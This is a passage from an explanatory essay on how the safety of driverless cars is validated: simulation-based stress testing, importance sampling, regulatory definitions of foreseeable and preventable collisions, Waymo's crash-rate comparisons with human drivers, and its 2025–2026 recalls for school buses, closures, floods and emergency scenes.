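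Testing an assumption avoids part of this problem. How hard other drivers brake depends little on the ego vehicle's planning code, so engineers can keep most of the evidence when they change the code. They can also collect it from cars with human drivers. If the recording cars met no braking above 8 m/s² in 300,000 hours, the rule of three would put the rate below one in 100,000 hours. To get from there to one in a billion, engineers would have to show that at most one such event in 10,000 leads to a fatal crash, and that fraction is as hard to measure as the link between near-accidents and accidents.

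### Searching for failures in simulation

Most simulated traffic is as uneventful as real traffic, so engineers search for dangerous situations directly. In falsification, they write a rule for the car in temporal logic and calculate its robustness, a number that is negative when the car breaks the rule. An optimisation program then varies the other road users' movements, the weather and the sensor errors to push the robustness below zero. A single such drive shows that the car can break the rule in that simulator.

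Many failures found in this way are too unlikely to matter. Adaptive stress testing uses reinforcement learning to control the car's surroundings and search for the most likely failures. *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (Corso, Du and colleagues, 2019) applied it to a simulated car approaching a pedestrian crossing. At each step, the learning program set six numbers: the pedestrian's acceleration in two directions, and the errors in the car's measurements of the pedestrian's position and velocity. The program lost points for every action according to how unlikely it was. If a run ended without a collision, it lost another 10,000 points, plus 1,000 for each metre between the car and the pedestrian. The program therefore learned to cause collisions using the most likely actions it could find.

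The researchers sampled 1,000 sequences of actions from the trained program and recorded those that ended in a collision. In the most common kind, the car was not at fault under RSS. In one, the car slowed down and the pedestrian walked into its side. The researchers then changed the reward so that a collision counted as a failure only if the car had also departed from the proper response. After that, every recorded collision involved improper driving, and in most of them the car drove improperly for more than a quarter of the time steps. In one, sensor errors kept the car from stopping for a pedestrian who walked out in front of it.

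RSS was used here only to judge the car, which drove by an ordinary car-following model. The verdicts depend on the RSS parameters, and Corso and colleagues warn that these also affect which failures the search finds. The definition of failure matters too. In a second experiment, with two cars and two pedestrians, a gap under half a metre counted as a failure even if the car was stationary. The search kept finding cases in which the leading car had stopped well before the crossing and a pedestrian then came too close to it. The researchers therefore rewarded the program for finding failures unlike its earlier ones.

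Finding a failure does not show how often it would happen. Importance sampling estimates this by simulating dangerous conditions more often than they occur and then correcting for the difference. If $p(x)$ is the probability of conditions $x$ in real traffic and $q(x)$ their probability in the simulations, the estimated collision rate from $N$ runs is

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{runs with a collision}} \frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}.$$

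Suppose the car ahead makes an emergency stop in one encounter in 100,000, and the ego vehicle hits it in a tenth of those. The collision rate is one in a million, so 10,000 ordinary runs would probably contain no collision. If engineers instead include an emergency stop in half of the 10,000 runs, about 500 end in a collision. Each collision has a weight of 0.00001/0.5 = 0.00002, and the formula returns one in a million. Ordinary simulation would need about 500 million runs for similar precision. But if emergency stops are ten times as common as the engineers assumed, the true collision rate is ten times the estimate.

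A search that finds no failure is weaker evidence than a proof, because it tries only some of the possible behaviours, while a reachable set contains all of them within its limits. Corso and colleagues' program controlled a pedestrian and the sensor errors, so it could not have found a crash caused by ice. The rule of three doesn't apply to a directed search, because the rule requires runs drawn at random from the traffic in question.

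The simulator may also be wrong about a new driving policy, even if it was accurate for the old one. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues imagine a simulator that predicts one policy's accident rate almost perfectly. Engineers then change the policy, and once in $10^8$ hours the new version does something odd that confuses human drivers and causes a crash. The simulator will miss these crashes if its simulated drivers do not get confused. Engineers therefore have to validate the simulator again for each new policy, which the researchers consider as hard as validating the policy itself.

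### Foreseeable and preventable collisions

No test can cover everything that might happen, so regulators have to decide which situations a car must handle. Under a 2021 United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping, the system "shall not cause any collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable". *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable* (De Gelder and Op den Camp, 2023) proposes numerical definitions for both terms.

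They treat a situation as foreseeable if it occurs more often than a chosen threshold, $\epsilon_F$, in events per hour. Engineers first list the kinds of scenario in the operational design domain, such as another car cutting in, and count how often each occurs in recorded driving. They then describe each case by measurements $x$, such as speeds and gaps, and look for a range that satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}[n]\,\big(1 - \Pr(x_L \le x \le x_U)\big) = \epsilon_F,$$

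where $\mathbb{E}[n]$ is the expected number of such scenarios per hour. Anything between $x_L$ and $x_U$ is foreseeable. Cases outside the range occur only $\epsilon_F$ times an hour.

Recordings contain few extreme cases, so de Gelder and Op den Camp offer two ways to estimate the probability. One places a small bell curve on every recorded case and adds the curves. The other uses extreme value theory, which shows that values above a high enough threshold nearly always follow one family of curves. Engineers fit a curve from this family to the largest recorded values and extend it beyond them.

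Here is an invented example for the braking of the car ahead. Braking occurs ten times an hour, and in 1% of cases it exceeds 4 m/s². The curve for these hardest cases has a scale of 0.5 m/s² and a shape parameter that determines how quickly the extremes die out. The table gives the hardest braking that counts as foreseeable:

| Threshold | Shape −0.05 | Shape 0 | Shape 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once in 10,000 hours | 6.9 m/s² | 7.5 m/s² | 9.0 m/s² |
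| Once in a million hours | 8.4 m/s² | 9.8 m/s² | 14.8 m/s² |

The three curves are almost identical where there is plenty of data, giving 36%, 37% and 39% as the share of cases above 4 m/s² that also exceed 4.5 m/s². They differ greatly in the region that matters for the limit, where the last curve gives a deceleration greater than the best car brakes can achieve. Extreme value theory is still better than taking the largest recorded value, which was only 2.01 m/s² on the Aachen campus, but the engineers should also check the result against the physics of tyres.

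If the threshold for an "unforeseeable" case is once in 10,000 hours of driving, a fleet of 3,000 cars that each drive ten hours a day would meet three such cases a day.

Under the regulation, a collision is preventable if a skilled and attentive human driver would have avoided it in simulation. An earlier method by Mattas and others runs each scenario with a fixed driver model, which either crashes or doesn't. De Gelder and Op den Camp simulate each scenario many times, letting the driver's response vary, and count the collision as preventable if the driver avoids it often enough.

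Suppose a car travelling at 25 m/s comes upon a stationary vehicle 75 m ahead and can brake at 7 m/s². It needs 45 m to brake, which leaves 1.2 seconds to react. If 60% of attentive drivers would react in time, a test that sets the threshold at 90% would class the collision as unpreventable. An automated car that responds in half a second would stop with 18 m to spare, yet under this test a crash would not count against it. A standard based on human drivers can therefore be lower than the technology could meet.

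### Crash rates of a driverless fleet

The 2017 mileage argument rested on the assumption that companies would need the evidence before they put cars on the road. By June 2026, Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, according to its own data. At 30 mph that is about nine million hours, in which human drivers would have had about nine fatal accidents at the 2017 rate. That mileage is enough to compare Waymo with human drivers, but it is less than 1% of the 30 billion miles.

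Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) made the most detailed comparison by outsiders in *Rise of the machines*, which they have submitted to a journal. They work with the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers. The comparison was difficult because companies had to report almost any contact to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, whereas people fail to report more than half of all crashes to the police, including about a third of those that cause injuries.

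The three researchers took the reports from July 2021 to December 2024, removed duplicates, and excluded cases that were not crashes, happened off public roads or did not involve the automated system. That left 736 crashes from all companies. The researchers read each description and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police about a similar crash in an ordinary car. A crash qualified if at least two of them agreed, and they counted the "maybe" cases as qualifying. Of the 159 that qualified, 64 involved Waymo cars without a driver, over about 50 million miles. The comparison group was all human driving in the same urban areas, excluding motorways.

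Waymo had 1.28 such crashes per million miles and human drivers had 4.06, a reduction of 68%. The rate ratio in the table is Waymo's rate divided by the human rate:

| Type of crash | Waymo crashes | Rate ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 64 | 0.32 | 0.25–0.40 |
| Hit the vehicle in front | 2 | 0.09 | 0.02–0.37 |
| Hit from behind | 13 | 0.60 | 0.35–1.03 |
| Side impact or at an angle | 23 | 0.39 | 0.26–0.59 |
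| Involved a cyclist | 3 | 1.19 | 0.38–3.69 |

The second and third rows cover crashes between two vehicles. The improvement is greatest where the car controls the gap, and smaller where safety depends on the driver behind. RSS also makes the rear vehicle responsible for the gap, although the study does not show how Waymo's software chooses its distances.

The result depends on how the researchers judged the crash descriptions. They classified 308 crashes of driverless Waymo cars as too minor to report. If they had counted all of these, Waymo's rate would have been almost twice the human rate. The difference would disappear only if they had misjudged 139 of the 308, which is hard to believe, since police were involved in only 16% of the crashes they classified as minor.

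The two groups are also imperfectly matched. Almost half of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with a limit of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of the human drivers' crashes, but nobody has published mileage by speed limit, so Teoh and colleagues could not correct for this. About half of the Waymo cars that crashed were empty, which reduces the number of people who can be hurt. In Austin, Waymo's rate was 3% above the human one, based on two crashes in only about half a million miles. The researchers stress that the result applies only to Waymo in the places they studied, and that beating the average driver, who is sometimes drunk or distracted, does not make a car safe.

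Waymo's own figures are more recent and cover five times the distance:

| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |

The first row corresponds to about three crashes, compared with 58 expected from human drivers. Three crashes in 271.3 million miles are compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.03 per million miles, which would still be a seventh of the benchmark.

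Some choices in the human benchmark make Waymo's estimated advantage larger, but Waymo would still have the lower injury crash rate without them. The company raises the human rate to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that people don't report. Without this correction, the reduction would be about 74%. It also weights the human rate towards the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. Its benchmark for San Francisco is 6.71 human injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues found 1.27 for an urban area that extends beyond the city to Oakland and other places. Against the lower figure, Waymo's present rate in San Francisco would be about 47% lower than that of human drivers instead of 90%. The weighting is reasonable because dense districts have more crashes, but the exact percentage warrants caution. The human benchmark also leaves out freeways and doesn't adjust for the time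 of day.

The 2017 objection about changes to the code still applies. No single version of the software drove all 271.3 million miles, so the figures reflect the company's process for producing and approving software. Teoh and colleagues point out that earlier studies found reductions of 64% in 2017 and 55% in 2024. This suggests that the process has remained effective as the service grew, which a proof about one version would not show. However, the crash record doesn't support a proof about the next version.

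### Failures on the road

The same fleet has repeatedly failed in particular situations. The records below don't show that Waymo relied on a formal proof in these cases, but they help identify what would have been wrong with such a proof.

**Construction zones.** In June 2026 Waymo recalled nearly 3,900 cars. Geo News' *Google's self-driving robotaxis recalled again after software issue* (2026) reports more than a dozen cases since early April in which cars drove past ramp-closure signs into closed sections of freeway, some with work under way. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes the danger as "driving at speed" in a construction zone. Geo News also reports that the cars did not recognise the signs, which points to a fault in perception. But Waymo's remedy was meant to improve both the cars' awareness of closures and their response to them, so the specified response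 may also have been wrong. The public record does not show which fault mattered in each case.

On 20 April, a Waymo car without passengers drove into a flooded lane in San Antonio, and the company recalled about 3,800 cars the next month. On faster roads, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car might detect a potentially impassable lane and slow down but not stop. In such cases, the car detected the hazard at least partly, but its specified response was wrong. A proof that the car always carries out its specified response would not have exposed that error.

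**School buses.** American drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* describes a Waymo car that slowed to 5 mph for a bus in September 2025 and then drove on before the arm had retracted. The car reacted to the bus but may have misread the arm or lights, or applied a rule that let it proceed too early. The recall covers software released from 20 August 2025 until the corrected version of 5 November, which fits the warning that any update can introduce a new failure.

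The correction may not have been enough. In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into 2,895 cars because most of the reported incidents happened after the update, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Schools had recorded 19 violations in Austin and six in Atlanta. In one Austin case, a car stopped briefly, then moved off while a student was crossing. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* reports that the inquiry has not yet established what caused the later incidents.

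Waymo replied that it had improved the cars' behaviour and had received no citations since March 2026. Under the rule of three, zero events support a claim about the rate only if the number of encounters is known, and Waymo did not give that number. The period also includes the summer holidays, and a violation leads to a citation only if someone sees it.

**Emergency scenes.** *NHTSA calls out autonomous cars for interfering with first responders* (Moon, 2026) reports that in July 2026 NHTSA identified a "pattern" of driverless cars interfering with first responders and demanded a solution from their makers. *NHTSA Slams Self-Driving Cars For Blocking Fire Trucks And Ambulances* (Leong, 2026) describes cars physically obstructing emergency services. The problem continued on 6 November, when a Waymo car tried to pass police who were slowing traffic on a freeway near San Francisco to clear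 debris. Several officers had to block it with their vehicles, according to Police1's *Driverless Waymo tries to pass CHP traffic break*. Earlier, a Waymo car had driven through a standoff in Los Angeles in which officers were holding a suspect at gunpoint.

The public accounts do not show whether these cars failed to recognise the police operation or recognised it and had no suitable rule. Both are plausible, since an officer's instructions are hard to write as a formula. Another assumption, that stopping is a safe last resort, failed during a power cut in San Francisco in 2025, when driverless cars stopped at dead traffic lights and in the middle of junctions, where a stopped car can block fire engines.

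In January 2026 a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries and leading to two federal investigations. According to Albeu's *SHBA-ja heton Waymo-n pasi robotaksitë dyshohet se nuk ndalojnë pranë autobusëve shkollorë* (2026), the child came out from behind a parked car, and the Waymo had slowed considerably before the impact. If that account is right, the question is what a car should assume about people it cannot see, and whether those assumptions should be more cautious near a school. The answer will depend partly on how fast a competent driver would likely have driven on that street.

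Crash statistics reveal almost nothing about most of these failures. A car that illegally passes a school bus without touching anyone is recorded as driving without a crash, but the same behaviour could injure a child another time. Engineers need to compare the number of failures with the number of school buses, closures and emergency scenes that the cars meet, but nobody has published that comparison. If such encounters are rare, a failure in one out of a thousand could be too small to notice in a fleet average.

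### What regulators ask for

Federal oversight in the United States mainly happens after something goes wrong. Companies must report crashes to NHTSA and recall vehicles with a safety defect, and the agency can then investigate whether the remedy worked. None of these steps involves formal proof. In June 2025, NHTSA raised the damage threshold for crash reports, which made them easier to compare with reports of human drivers' crashes, but companies still don't have to report mileage. Teoh and colleagues found 41 crashes of driverless cars from Waymo's former competitor Cruise that met their standard, but could not calculate a crash rate. They recommend requiring companies to report mileage by month, place and type of operation. IIHS president David Harkey warns in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that the present system cannot keep track of a large expansion.

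A regulator can also set behavioural competencies, which are driving tasks a car must be able to perform, such as stopping for a school bus or giving way to an ambulance. Adding a pass mark turns a competency into a performance standard. NHTSA's demand about emergency scenes concerns one such competency. Engineers can express some competencies as formal specifications, but a test still samples only a few cases. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues warn that developers may tune a car to pass the known scenarios, and that passing them is weak evidence of how the car will handle similar ones.

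The United Nations regulation on lane keeping sets its standard in advance, but it compares the car with a simulated human driver, so the natural evidence for compliance comes from simulation and recorded traffic. A proof could help to show that the car avoids every collision within the foreseeable range, if the proof takes its limits from that range. The broader global rules adopted in June 2026 apply to the whole driving system, so a theorem about one manoeuvre cannot show that a car meets them.

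Developers can combine the different kinds of evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Waymo says its safety case explains the system, the methods and measures used to validate it, and the test results. The company uses this process to decide whether a software release is ready. It then uses the crash record to check that the process works, but does not treat the lower crash rate as proof that the cars are safe enough.

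In a safety case, a proof of safe following would support the claim that the car will not hit the vehicle in front if the listed conditions hold. Each condition is then a separate claim that needs its own evidence. Engineers need recorded traffic to support the assumed limit on the lead vehicle's braking, road tests to support the figure for the car's own braking, and labelled sensor data to support the assumed error in the measured gap. They also have to show that the car's software matches the rule they proved. If a driver in front of a fleet car later brakes harder than the limit, engineers know which claim has failed and which distance to recalculate, even if nobody was hurt.
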